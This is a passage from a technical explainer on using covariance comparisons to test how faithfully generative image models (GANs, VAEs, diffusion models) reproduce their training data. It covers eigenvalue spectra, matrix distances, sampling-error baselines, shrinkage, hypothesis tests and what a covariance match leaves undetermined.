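# Comparing the covariance of generated samples with the training-data covariance as a fidelity test for generative models

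## What covariance says about images, and why it is used as a check

A generative model, or *generator*, is a program that learns from a collection of examples and produces new ones of the same kind. A generator trained on photographs of faces, for example, outputs faces of people who do not exist. One of the simplest ways to test whether the output is faithful to the training data is to compare covariances. The covariance of two pixels measures how strongly they brighten and darken together from one image to the next. Researchers compute it for every pair of pixels, once across the training images and once across the generated ones. If the two sets of covariances differ by more than sampling error, the generator does not accurately reproduce the training data, even if its images look good.

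### What a generator has to reproduce

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generative modelling in terms of probability. The training images are independent draws from an unknown data distribution, which gives a probability to every region of the space of possible images. The generator has its own distribution, set by the parameters of a neural network, and training adjusts those parameters to shrink some measure of the gap between the two. The generator succeeds if its distribution gives every region the same probability as the data distribution does. If three per cent of the training photographs show someone in a hat, about three per cent of the samples should too, and the hats should appear with the same mix of ages, backgrounds and lighting as in the data. These frequencies can only be measured over many images, not from a single one.

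*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with three imaginary models whose samples are points in a plane. Model A puts its points close to the real data and covers all of it. Model B also covers all the real data, but scatters many more points where there is none. Model C puts every point next to a real one but leaves whole stretches of the data uncovered, a fault that inspecting its samples one at a time would not reveal.

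*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an extreme case of this kind of failure. A lookup table that stores enough training images and returns them will produce convincing pictures, but it is a very poor model of any image outside the table. Looking at more samples doesn't help much, because a person can inspect only a tiny fraction of the possible images. A generator that can make only a small fraction of the plausible images will therefore usually pass visual inspection.

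### GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

The generative adversarial network (GAN) is one of three kinds of image generator that come up repeatedly in work on covariance. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. The discriminator is trained to answer correctly, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator scores highly. Lai and colleagues show that, with an ideal discriminator, this training amounts to reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference, between the distributions of real and generated images. In practice the discriminator is not ideal, and *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports GAN images that were "visually appealing" but had the wrong covariance and sometimes even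 the wrong mean.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which maps each image to a range of short numerical codes, with a decoder, which maps codes back to images. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that decoding a random code from that distribution produces a new image. The blur in VAE images arises where the codes of different images overlap, because there the decoder that minimises squared error outputs the average of those images.

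A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes a version in which training mixes each image with random noise, in proportions ranging from almost no noise to almost pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

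### From two pixels to a covariance matrix

Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, introduces covariance through a bet. A gambler may study a set of greyscale photographs, each 96 pixels on a side, for as long as they like. A stranger picks a few of the images at random and, for each one, gives the positions of two pixels and the brightness of one of them. The gambler has to guess the brightness of the other. The average brightness at the second pixel's position is little help, because in this set (a cleaned part of the STL10 collection) the average and the spread are nearly the same all over the frame, so every guess would be nearly the same. The known pixel is more useful. In one round its brightness is 0.94, where 1 is white, and the hidden pixel is only two columns and three rows away, so both may be sky and similarly bright.

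How much this helps depends on the covariance. Suppose both pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.9. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from the mean, which is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.056. If the visible pixel is 0.94, the best straight-line guess for the hidden pixel is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.94 − 0.5), or about 0.90, and the typical error falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

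If we plot the pair for thousands of images, with one pixel on each axis, the points form a long thin cloud along the diagonal. The cloud's two axes are the *principal components* of the data, and the variance along each is an *eigenvalue*. The long axis corresponds to the brightness the two pixels share, with variance 0.119. The short axis corresponds to the difference between them, with variance 0.006, nineteen times less. The two pixels have identical variances, so the cloud's elongated shape can't be seen from either pixel alone.

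The same definitions carry over to whole images. Treat an image as a list of d numbers x₁, …, x_d; a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The mean μ is the list of average values, and the covariance matrix C is the d × d table with entries

Cᵢⱼ = E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The variances of the single coordinates lie on the diagonal. The principal components are d patterns at right angles to one another (each of them can be displayed as an image), no two of which vary together in the data, and the list of their variances from largest to smallest is the *eigenvalue spectrum*. Nobody has the distribution itself, only images from it. The average over the training set gives the *training covariance*, an estimate of the *population covariance* of the distribution the images came from.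 A generator's covariance is likewise an estimate from however many samples one cares to draw.

Mean and covariance are the start of a longer series. The average of a product of two coordinates is a second moment, of three a third moment, and so on. *Cumulants* carry much the same information in a tidier form, because each one leaves out whatever the lower orders already imply. The second cumulant is the covariance, and the third is the average product of three deviations from the mean. The fourth, writing y for the deviations, is

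E[yᵢyⱼyₖyₗ] − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ.

For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve and its many-dimensional versions), every cumulant beyond the second is zero. A fair coin flip scored as +1 or −1 has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve, 0 and 1, but its fourth cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2. Statistics that the mean and covariance do not determine, such as this one, are called *higher-order statistics*.

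### The covariance of natural images

The covariance of photographs is very regular. In Randono's measurements, it is highest between adjacent pixels and falls off with distance at roughly the same rate in every direction and in every part of the frame. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) treats this independence from position as perhaps the simplest property to expect of a large and varied collection, since there is no reason for neighbouring pixels to be related differently on the left of an image than on the right. The same property makes it possible to sort the variance of images by spatial frequency, from coarse patterns to fine. Randono also shows that drawing every pixel independently, with the measured mean and standard deviation, produces television static that looks nothing like a photograph, even though the diagonal of the covariance matrix is correct.

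The regularity is clearer in the eigenvalues. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, computed them for CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, and for random patches from ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled pictures. In both, the eigenvalues follow an approximate power law, with the variance of the j-th component proportional to j^(−α) for some exponent α. The variances of single pixels, however, are comparable across the whole image. As in the two-pixel example, the covariance matrix has a nearly flat diagonal but a steep spectrum.

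The components with the largest variance are broad patterns of light and colour, while finer detail appears in components with less variance. Merger and Goldt plotted spectra for CelebA, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They describe the leading components as long-range features, such as those that control the background colour or the placement of shadows. If the spectrum followed an exact power law with exponent 1.3 over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the first ten components would hold about 63 per cent of the total variance and the first hundred about 85 per cent. The other 2,972 would share the remaining 15 per cent, so a generator could be badly wrong about most of the components and still have nearly the right total variance. The result of any single-number comparison of two covariance matrices therefore depends on how much weight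 it gives to the small components.

The power law fits well enough to be useful, but its exponent depends on which eigenvalues are fitted and on the size of the image patches. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, get 1.35 for CIFAR-10 when they fit the 11th to the 200th eigenvalue, and 1.29 when they fit the first hundred. Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026), in *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, find exponents from 1.24 to 1.85 for patches between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 pixels from four image collections, with lower exponents for larger patches. A power law fitted all ten of their cases better than an exponential decay did, by factors of 2.4 to 20. However, the spectra bend gradually away from a single straight line on a logarithmic plot, and the smallest eigenvalues drop below it.

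*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses a similar, earlier finding by Levi and Oz. Across varied image datasets, they found around ten large eigenvalues, then a long power-law range with an exponent of at most 1.5, then a tail of small eigenvalues. That limit fits the CIFAR-10 figures but not the steepest of the small-patch figures, probably because of patch size and fitting range more than a real conflict. Comparing eigenvalues rank by rank is a better check on a generator than comparing fitted exponents, because two spectra can share an exponent and still differ at the top and in the tail.

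### Why stop at pairs

There are practical and mathematical reasons to compare only covariance, even though it misses some of the structure in photographs. Covariance describes pixels two at a time, but photographs are not Gaussian, and their edges, textures and objects all involve more than two pixels at once.

The obvious alternative is likelihood, the probability density that a generator assigns to real images it has not trained on. Many generators cannot provide it exactly. GANs give no expression for it, as *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) points out, and Lai and colleagues classify VAEs and diffusion models as giving only a bound or an approximation. Comparing covariances requires only samples from the generator, so the same test applies to all three kinds.

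A generator with gross faults can also have a high likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe one that samples from an excellent model one time in a hundred and outputs white noise the other ninety-nine. Its log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, about 4.6, while the log-likelihoods of different models of 32 × 32 images can differ by thousands. A covariance check would catch this generator. If the noise has the same mean as the images, the covariance between neighbouring pixels drops to a hundredth of its proper value.

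A covariance matrix C also determines the variance of every weighted sum of pixels, such as the average brightness, the top half minus the bottom half, or the response of an edge filter. For weights w, that variance is wᵀCw, so two sets of images with the same covariance matrix have the same variance for every such sum. If the matrices differ, at least one sum has a different variance. The eigenvector of the difference matrix whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value gives the unit-length weights for which the variances differ most. Displayed as an image, it shows a pattern that the generator produces with too much or too little variance.

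For Gaussian data, the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution, so comparing them would be a complete check. They are also enough to build a generator, which draws white noise, multiplies it by the matrix square root of the covariance C and adds the mean. Maillard and Goldt study essentially this construction as the simplest case of a generative model, but warn that matching low-order statistics does not guarantee good and varied samples. A Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real images, called a *Gaussian clone*, is a useful comparison because any difference between it and the images must come from higher-order statistics.

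The last consideration is cost. The order of multiplication does not matter, so many entries in a table of moments are repeats, but the number of distinct ones still grows very fast. For a 32 × 32 colour image:

| Order | Distinct moments | Storage at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 4.7 million | 19 megabytes |
| Third | 4.8 billion | 19 gigabytes |
| Fourth | 3.7 trillion | 15 terabytes |

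Estimating higher-order moments is a bigger problem than storing them. The 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 contain about 184 million numbers, which is 39 for every second moment, but there are 26 third moments to estimate for every number in the dataset.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) proves a similar result about learning. For a simple denoiser on artificial data, the number of samples needed to learn pairwise structure grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number needed to learn the fourth cumulant grows at least as fast as the cube of the dimension. For a dimension of 3,072, the cube is about 29 billion. However, when the pairwise and higher-order structure have correlated hidden causes, a number of samples proportional to the dimension is enough to learn both. The result concerns one training procedure, so it applies only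 loosely to measuring cumulants.

Even second-order statistics take much more computation and memory as images grow. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 coordinates, so the covariance matrix has about 19 billion distinct entries. At that size it is more practical to summarise the covariance by spatial frequency, or to replace the pixels with a shorter list of features.

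## How two covariance matrices are compared

A researcher prepares the real and generated images in the same way, computes a covariance matrix from each set, and reduces the difference between the two matrices to a number. Each step involves a choice that can change the conclusion. The researcher also needs a reference value for judging the number, because even two batches of real photographs never have exactly the same covariance matrix.

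### Preparing the images

The generated and training images must be in the same units, because covariances scale with the square of the pixel values. Generators usually work with rescaled pixels. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the universal structure in deterministic generative diffusion*, rescale the pixels of CIFAR-10 to run from −1 to 1 before estimating the covariance. Fournier and Urbani (2024), in *Generative modeling through internal high-dimensional chaotic activity*, do the same for MNIST, whose files store brightness as a number from 0 to 255. Covariances on the 0–255 scale are about 16,000 times larger, so mixing the two scales produces an enormous mismatch unrelated to the generator. Resizing only one of the sets causes a subtler mismatch, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes variance from the fine detail.

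The next step is to subtract from each set its own average image and compute

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ,

where x₁, …, xₙ are the images written as lists of numbers and x̄ is their average. Because each set loses its own average, two covariance matrices can agree when the average images do not, and the means need a separate comparison.

Some researchers reduce the number of coordinates before comparing the matrices. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) proposes covariance distance as a routine test of generators. It represents each image in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) by its first 50 principal components, which hold 86.3 per cent of the variance. This makes the matrices small and easy to estimate, but the comparison ignores the other 734 directions.

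### One matrix, or one per class

Many image collections come in classes, such as the ten digits of MNIST. We can pool all the images into one covariance matrix or compute one for each class. If class k makes up a fraction pₖ of the images and has mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ, the law of total covariance gives the pooled matrix as

C = Σₖ pₖCₖ + Σₖ pₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ.

The first sum is the average covariance within the classes, and the second is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean μ. A pooled comparison uses only the total, so errors in the two terms can cancel.

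Suppose two pixels have mean 0 and variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, and their correlation is +0.8 in the first class and −0.8 in the second. When the classes are pooled, the pixels are uncorrelated. A generator that keeps these means and variances but makes the pixels uncorrelated within each class reproduces the pooled covariance matrix exactly, even though its correlation is off by 0.8 in both classes. Similarly, a generator that takes a label as input may have two labels swapped, so that it draws cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats. If it draws both equally often, its pooled output can still match the training data perfectly.

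The pooled variance can also be wrong when the generator reproduces each class correctly. For example, if a single measurement has variance 1 within each of two equally sized classes, and the class means are +3 and −3, the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10. A generator that reproduces both classes perfectly, but produces one of them 80 per cent of the time, has a pooled variance of only 6.76. A per-class comparison would show that its images are fine and its class frequencies are wrong.

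Riasat applies the same identity to the codes inside a VAE. A standard encoder assigns each image a distribution of codes whose coordinates vary independently, so the within-image term is diagonal. The second term is the covariance of the means of those distributions across images, and it can contain any correlations.

Each per-class matrix is estimated from fewer images than the pooled matrix. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 50,000 in total, so the sampling error of each class's matrix is roughly three times larger. When labels are available, both versions are worth computing, because the pooled matrix is more precise and the per-class matrices show whether differences in separate classes cancel when pooled.

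### The distances in use

From here on, C is the covariance matrix of the real images and G that of the generated ones. The most common covariance distance is the *Frobenius distance*, which treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the ordinary distance between the lists:

‖C − G‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)²).

Dividing the norm of the difference between the two matrices by ‖C‖ gives a relative error. Fournier and Urbani, who train networks with chaotic internal dynamics as generators, instead average the squared differences over pairs of different pixels only. This leaves out the diagonal, so a generator could get every pixel's variance wrong without changing the result.

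When only the pattern of correlations matters, we can divide each covariance by the standard deviations of its two pixels and take the Frobenius distance between the resulting correlation matrices. Riasat recommends this version when the result should not depend on units. Correlations are undefined for pixels that never change, such as those in the black borders of MNIST images, because the calculation divides zero by zero.

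The *RV coefficient*, which Robert and Escoufier introduced in 1976, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

RV = tr(CG) / √(tr(C²) tr(G²)),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It equals 1 whenever one matrix is a multiple of the other. A generator that doubled the contrast of every image would quadruple all the covariances and still have an RV of exactly 1.

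Another approach is to compare only the sorted eigenvalues. Fournier and Urbani do something close to this with the singular values of the table of images, which, once the mean is subtracted, are the square roots of the eigenvalues up to a constant factor. They found that which of their networks was best sometimes depended on which of their four quality measures they used. Eigenvalues alone are a weak test because they don't show which patterns the variances belong to. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would make each one look like static but leave the eigenvalues unchanged. A better option is to measure the variance of the generated images along each principal component of the real images.

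The last two distances come from treating both sets as Gaussian. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, over samples from the generated Gaussian, of the logarithm of the generated density divided by the real one. With equal means it is

KL = ½ [tr(C⁻¹G) − d − ln(det G / det C)].

If the two matrices share their principal components, each component contributes ½(q − 1 − ln q), where q is its generated variance divided by its real variance. The contribution depends only on this ratio, so a component with a tiny variance has as much influence as the largest. The formula is not symmetric in C and G.

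The *Fréchet distance* between two Gaussians (also the Bures–Wasserstein or 2-Wasserstein distance) is the root of the smallest mean squared displacement that would turn one into the other. With means μ and ν, its square is

‖μ − ν‖² + tr(C + G − 2(C^(1/2) G C^(1/2))^(1/2)).

When two Gaussians have the same mean and their covariance matrices have the same principal components, the squared Fréchet distance between them is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those components. The Fréchet inception distance applies the general formula to features from a neural network instead of pixels.

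### A worked example

Suppose the real images have three principal components with variances 100, 1 and 0.01, and the generated images have the same components with variances 99, 1 and 0.0001. The first component might be overall brightness, where losing 1 per cent of the variance is harmless. The third might be fine texture, where the generated images are missing 99 per cent of the variance.

| Covariance distance | Value | Share from the 1% error | Share from the lost detail |
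|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius, squared | 1.0001 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Fréchet, squared | 0.0106 | 24% | 76% |
| Gaussian KL | 1.81 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

The Frobenius distance is about 1, or one per cent of ‖C‖, and comes almost entirely from the brightness. The KL divergence comes almost entirely from the texture, and would be about 47 if C and G were exchanged, because samples with real texture are very improbable under a model that has almost none. The Fréchet distance lies between the two. The RV coefficient is one part in a hundred million below 1, and the correlation matrices in these coordinates are identical.

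The same thing happens with photographs. On the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum with exponent 1.3, a generator that reproduces the first hundred components perfectly and produces nothing in the rest has a relative Frobenius distance of only 1.7 per cent, although all the finest detail is missing. The squared Fréchet distance equals the missing variance, 15 per cent of the total, and the KL divergence is infinite. A Frobenius distance of a few per cent on photographs is therefore weak evidence about texture. When a generator's fine detail is in doubt, the variance ratios along the real principal components are more informative than any of these single numbers.

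### What a small distance guarantees

Riasat asks how a covariance mismatch affects someone who analyses generated data in place of real data. The argument starts with two variables that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ in the real data, but correlation −ρ in the generated data. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both datasets. The covariance matrices differ by 2ρ in both off-diagonal entries, so the Frobenius distance between them is 2√2 ρ.

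The slope of the best straight line for predicting Y from X is the covariance divided by the variance of X, so the sign flip changes the slope from ρ to −ρ. In the bet on two pixels, with a visible brightness of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.9, the gambler guessed 0.90 for the hidden pixel. A gambler who had studied images from the sign-flipped generator would guess 0.10.

The theorem behind this example says that if X and Y each have the same variance in both distributions, the change in slope is

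‖C − G‖ / (√2 σ²),

where σ² is the variance of X. The proof is short. With equal variances, the matrices differ by some amount Δ in two entries, which makes the Frobenius distance √2 |Δ|, and the slope changes by |Δ|/σ². The condition on the variances is essential. If the covariance stays at 5 while the variance of X rises from 1 to 2, the slope drops by 2.5, whereas the formula would give 0.71.

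Riasat's other guarantee concerns principal component analysis. No eigenvalue of G can differ from the eigenvalue of the same rank in C by more than the Frobenius distance. This bound is absolute, so for a small eigenvalue it may permit an error many times the eigenvalue itself. For the components as directions, the result uses a classical theorem of Davis and Kahan. Take the space that the first k components span. The sine of the largest angle between the real and generated versions of this space is at most

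2‖C − G‖ / gap,

where the gap is the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues of C.

In a 2 × 2 example, the real matrix has variances 3 and 1 and no covariance, and the generated matrix has the same variances but a covariance of ε. The Frobenius distance is √2 ε and the gap between the real matrix's eigenvalues is 2, so the bound is √2 ε. The exact angle between the leading eigenvectors is ½ arctan ε. At ε = 0.5, the sine of that angle is about 0.23 and the bound is about 0.71.

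Riasat describes the bound as nearly tight, but in this example it is at least 2.8 times the true value. A factor of √2 comes from using the Frobenius norm where the largest eigenvalue of the difference would suffice, and a factor of 2 comes from the version of the theorem used. The bound reaches 1, where it stops being informative, at ε = 0.71, not at √2 as the paper states. The paper uses ε = 2.5 to illustrate an unstable case, but this value does not give a covariance matrix, because beyond ε = √3 some weighted sum of the two variables would have a negative variance. As ε increases to √3, the angle grows smoothly to 30 degrees, with no sudden change when the distance passes the eigenvalue gap.

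These corrections matter for the paper's recommended diagnostic, the Frobenius distance divided by the gap, which counts values below 1 as stable. The bound is informative only when this ratio is below one half. At larger ratios the components may still be accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

For photographs, the gaps between successive eigenvalues shrink quickly. With the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum, the bound is informative about the first component only when the relative Frobenius distance is under 26 per cent, and about the space of the first ten components only when it is under 0.26 per cent. Sampling error alone is usually larger than this second threshold.

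### How large the distance is for a perfect generator

Two samples from the same distribution have different covariance matrices, and for Gaussian data we can calculate how different. For the covariance matrix S of n samples with known mean zero, Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, use the identity

E[tr(S²)] = ((n + 1) tr(C²) + (tr C)²) / n.

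Subtracting tr(C²) gives the expected squared Frobenius distance between S and C, which is ((tr C)² + tr(C²))/n. A second independent sample has an error of the same size, so the expected squared distance between the two samples is twice that. Dividing by tr(C²) and taking the root gives a typical relative distance of

√(2(r + 1)/n), with r = (tr C)² / tr(C²).

In *An F-Type Normal-Reference Calibration for High-Dimensional Covariance Testing*, Wang (2026) derives the general version for unknown means. For Gaussian data, the only change is that n becomes n − 1.

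The number r is an effective dimension, which equals d when all the eigenvalues are the same and approaches 1 when one of them dominates. With 10,000 samples on each side, a perfect generator has a relative distance of about 78 per cent if r is 3,072, but only 5 per cent if r is 10. Images are close to the second case. Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured r = 9.2 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates. They measured r = 1,136.5 for recordings of spoken digits, which would put a perfect generator's relative distance at 48 per cent for the same number of samples. The steep spectrum of images makes the Frobenius distance easy to estimate, but also means that the distance reflects very little of the fine detail.

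Riasat's rule of thumb is about five samples per dimension. By the formula above, that would leave a relative distance of 63 per cent for data with a flat spectrum and under 4 per cent for data like CIFAR-10, so for the Frobenius distance, r is a better guide to the sample size needed than d.

Sampling noise can hide large faults. With Gaussian data and 10,000 images on each side, the generator with nothing beyond the first hundred components has a typical distance of 4.74 per cent, compared with 4.71 per cent for a perfect generator. The fault adds a little to the distance, but the missing components contribute no sampling noise, and the two effects nearly cancel. The variance along any one component has a relative standard error of only √(2/n), or 1.4 per cent, so measuring the components one at a time would easily reveal the fault.

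Photographs are not Gaussian, and the true noise depends on their fourth moments. It is larger than the formula gives if some images have much more contrast than others. The safest baseline is therefore the distance between two random halves of the real images, computed for many splits. If the distance between one half and an equally large batch of generated images falls within the range of these baseline distances, the comparison has found no difference. The batches must be the same size because the noise depends on n. Splitting the training set shows how much a sample of that size fluctuates, but testing for agreement with the population covariance requires images that the generator was not trained on.

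The bootstrap, which redraws with replacement from the existing samples, is a poor substitute. In a test on 113 samples of gene-expression data with 50 genes, Riasat measured a distance of 49.35, but the bootstrap interval ran from 63.94 to 158.51. Riasat attributes this to a sample that is small for the dimension, but the interval also missed the measured distance with 60,000 Fashion-MNIST images and a generator that was almost exactly right. The simpler explanation is that redrawing adds a second round of sampling noise to the one already in the distance. When the distributions are equal, the bootstrapped distance is too large by a factor of about √2.

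### Too few samples for the dimension

A covariance matrix computed from n images has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at least 2,073 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are therefore zero, whatever the population covariance is. The Frobenius and Fréchet distances are still defined for such singular matrices, but the KL divergence is not, because it requires an inverse and the logarithm of a determinant.

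Having more samples than dimensions is no cure. For two Gaussian samples of size n from the same distribution, the expected KL divergence between the fitted covariances is

d(d + 1) / (2(n − d − 1)),

whatever the spectrum. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000 this is about 100, far more than the 1.8 that a hundredfold loss in one component added in the worked example. Because every component counts equally, every component also adds its share of noise. Restricting the comparison to the first 50 components brings the expected value down to 0.026. The choice between the Frobenius distance and the KL divergence is therefore partly a choice between missing faults in the small components and having too few images to measure them.

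A common remedy is *shrinkage*, which replaces S by a weighted average of S and a simpler matrix. Chen, Wiesel and colleagues use

(1 − w)S + w (tr S / d) I,

where I is the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue moves towards the average one and none stays at zero. They derive the weight w that minimises the expected squared error for Gaussian data and two ways to approximate it when C is unknown. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) presents this as a trade between the high variance of S and the bias of the simpler matrix.

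For a flat spectrum the best weight is 1, since the simple matrix is exactly right. For the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum and 1,000 images it is only about 0.01, which is still enough to make the matrix invertible. Riasat recommends a shrinkage estimator of this kind, the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, when the dimension is far larger than the sample size. However, shrinkage can hide a generator's loss of fine detail, because it replaces the smallest eigenvalues of both the generated and training covariance matrices with artificial values.

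### Formal tests

Statisticians have studied the same problem as a hypothesis test, often with genetic data in mind. The classical likelihood-ratio test uses determinants, and Li and Chen (2012), in *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices*, point out that its statistic becomes infinite or undefined when either sample has fewer observations than variables. They instead use an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius distance between the two population covariance matrices, C and G. They expand that distance as tr(C²) + tr(G²) − 2tr(CG) and estimate each term separately.

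The obvious estimate of tr(C²), tr(S²), is too large because it multiplies each image's deviations by themselves. Li and Chen instead use products of different images. If x and y are independent images with mean zero, the average of (xᵀy)² is exactly tr(C²). With corrections for an unknown mean, the resulting estimate of the squared Frobenius distance averages to zero when the covariances are equal, though it can be negative in a particular sample. This makes it a better number to report than the raw Frobenius distance, even if the test isn't run. *Two-Sample Covariance Inference in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models* (2025) builds a test on the same idea for elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian and similar distributions with heavier tails.

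When the covariances are equal, the standard error of Li and Chen's estimate is about 2(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) tr(C²), where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. With 10,000 images on each side, the estimate for the generator that lacks everything beyond the first hundred components would be only three-quarters of a standard error from zero, and the test would usually miss the difference. With 50,000 training images and a million generated ones, the estimate would be about seven standard errors from zero. Images are easy to generate, so there is seldom a reason to generate only 10,000.

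The test's critical values are less reliable for images. Their derivation requires that no small group of eigenvalues dominates, so that the ratio tr(C⁴)/(tr C²)² is close to zero. For the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum, this ratio is about 0.6. Wang simulated data with one dominant eigenvalue, in 50 and 200 dimensions with 20 to 80 samples per group, and found that a nominal 5 per cent test rejected equal covariances 9 to 11 per cent of the time. Wang's own version rejected them 7 to 9 per cent of the time, and the theory implies that some of the error remains however large the samples are. Critical values obtained by repeatedly splitting the real data and comparing the parts do not require this assumption about the eigenvalues.

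Cai, Liu and Xia (2013), in *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery*, divide the difference in each entry by its estimated standard error and use the largest result as the test statistic, where Li and Chen use a sum. With 3,072 coordinates there are 4.7 million distinct entries, and by their formula at least one must differ by about 5.7 standard errors for the test to reject equality at the 5 per cent level. According to *Multi-level Thresholding Test for High Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019), tests based on squared distance do well against many weak differences, and tests based on the maximum do well against a few strong ones. A slight blur over the whole image produces many weak differences, while a defect that always appears in the same corner produces a few strong ones.

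The maximum test also assumes that the eigenvalues of the correlation matrices stay bounded as the dimension grows. This is doubtful for photographs, where the largest component involves nearly every pixel. The test's practical advantage is that its standardised differences also help show where the matrices differ. Cai and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, keeping only the differences above a threshold recovers exactly the entries where the two covariance matrices differ. Applied to a generator, this procedure would list the pixel pairs whose covariance the generator gets wrong.

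## What a covariance match leaves undetermined

A generator can match the covariance of the training data and still produce the wrong distribution, because infinitely many distributions share any given mean and covariance. This is true even for 32 × 32 colour images, where the mean and covariance together contain about 4.7 million numbers. A mismatch that sampling error can't explain does prove that the distributions differ, since identical distributions have identical covariance matrices.

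Matching means and covariances show that two distributions are equal only if we already know that both belong to a family, such as the Gaussians, in which the mean and covariance determine the distribution. Photographs aren't Gaussian, and we have no reason to expect a neural network's output to be. A program that returns copies of its training images also matches the training covariance.

If the covariances match, every weighted sum of pixels has the same variance in the generated samples as in the training data, but the frequency with which two pixels are nearly white together can still differ. Riasat compares two models in which each variable has the same distribution but joint extremes have very different probabilities, and says that a covariance distance cannot measure this fault.

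### The Fréchet formula as a lower bound

The Fréchet distance makes this asymmetry precise. For Gaussians it equals the 2-Wasserstein distance W, which is also defined for non-Gaussian distributions. W is the root-mean-square distance between paired points when the points of one distribution are matched with those of the other to make that distance as small as possible. Gelbrich proved in 1990 that for any two distributions with means μ and ν and covariances C and G, W is at least as large as the Fréchet distance computed from those means and covariances.

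A large Fréchet distance therefore guarantees that the distributions are far apart, whatever their shapes, but a distance of zero doesn't show that they are close, because it implies only that W is at least zero, which is always true.

Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, derive the bound from an earlier result of Dowson and Landau. If X and Y are paired samples with mean zero and covariances C and G, their mean squared distance is tr C + tr G − 2 tr K, where K is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and those of Y. The distance is therefore smallest when the pairing makes tr K as large as possible. Because no weighted sum of the coordinates of X and Y can have a negative variance, tr K is at most tr (C^(1/2) G C^(1/2))^(1/2), which gives the Fréchet formula. Two Gaussians always have a pairing that reaches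 this limit, but other distributions may not.

The exact condition for equality appears in work by del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions*. If C is invertible, equality holds only when one particular map turns the first distribution into the second. The map subtracts μ, multiplies by the matrix

A = C^(−1/2) (C^(1/2) G C^(1/2))^(1/2) C^(−1/2)

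and adds ν. When C = G, this matrix is the identity. If the means match as well, the map leaves every point where it was, so equality requires the two distributions to be the same. A generator with the right mean and covariance and anything else wrong thus has a Fréchet distance of zero and a Wasserstein distance above zero.

The Fréchet formula is exact for two Gaussians, and also for any two elliptical distributions (those whose density is constant on ellipsoids) if their densities fall off from the centre in the same way. *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions* (Ansari and Rüschendorf, 2026) works out the extra distance when the densities fall off differently. For a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, both with identity covariance, the paper's figures imply a squared Wasserstein distance of 20 per cent of the total variance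 in two dimensions, 35 per cent in a hundred and 40 per cent in a million. The Fréchet formula gives zero in all three cases.

Several papers between 2016 and 2019, one of them by del Barrio, claimed that the formula is exact for any family made by shifting and stretching a single distribution. Del Barrio and colleagues correct this by proving that it is exact for every pair in such a family only if the family is elliptical. It can fail, for example, for two differently stretched copies of a uniform distribution over a square.

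### Two coins and a Gaussian

The following three distributions over two pixels are different, but all have the identity matrix as their covariance. In the first, each pixel is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the four equally likely outcomes are the corners of a square. The second rotates that square by 45 degrees, which moves the corners to (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). The third is the standard Gaussian, with two independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1.

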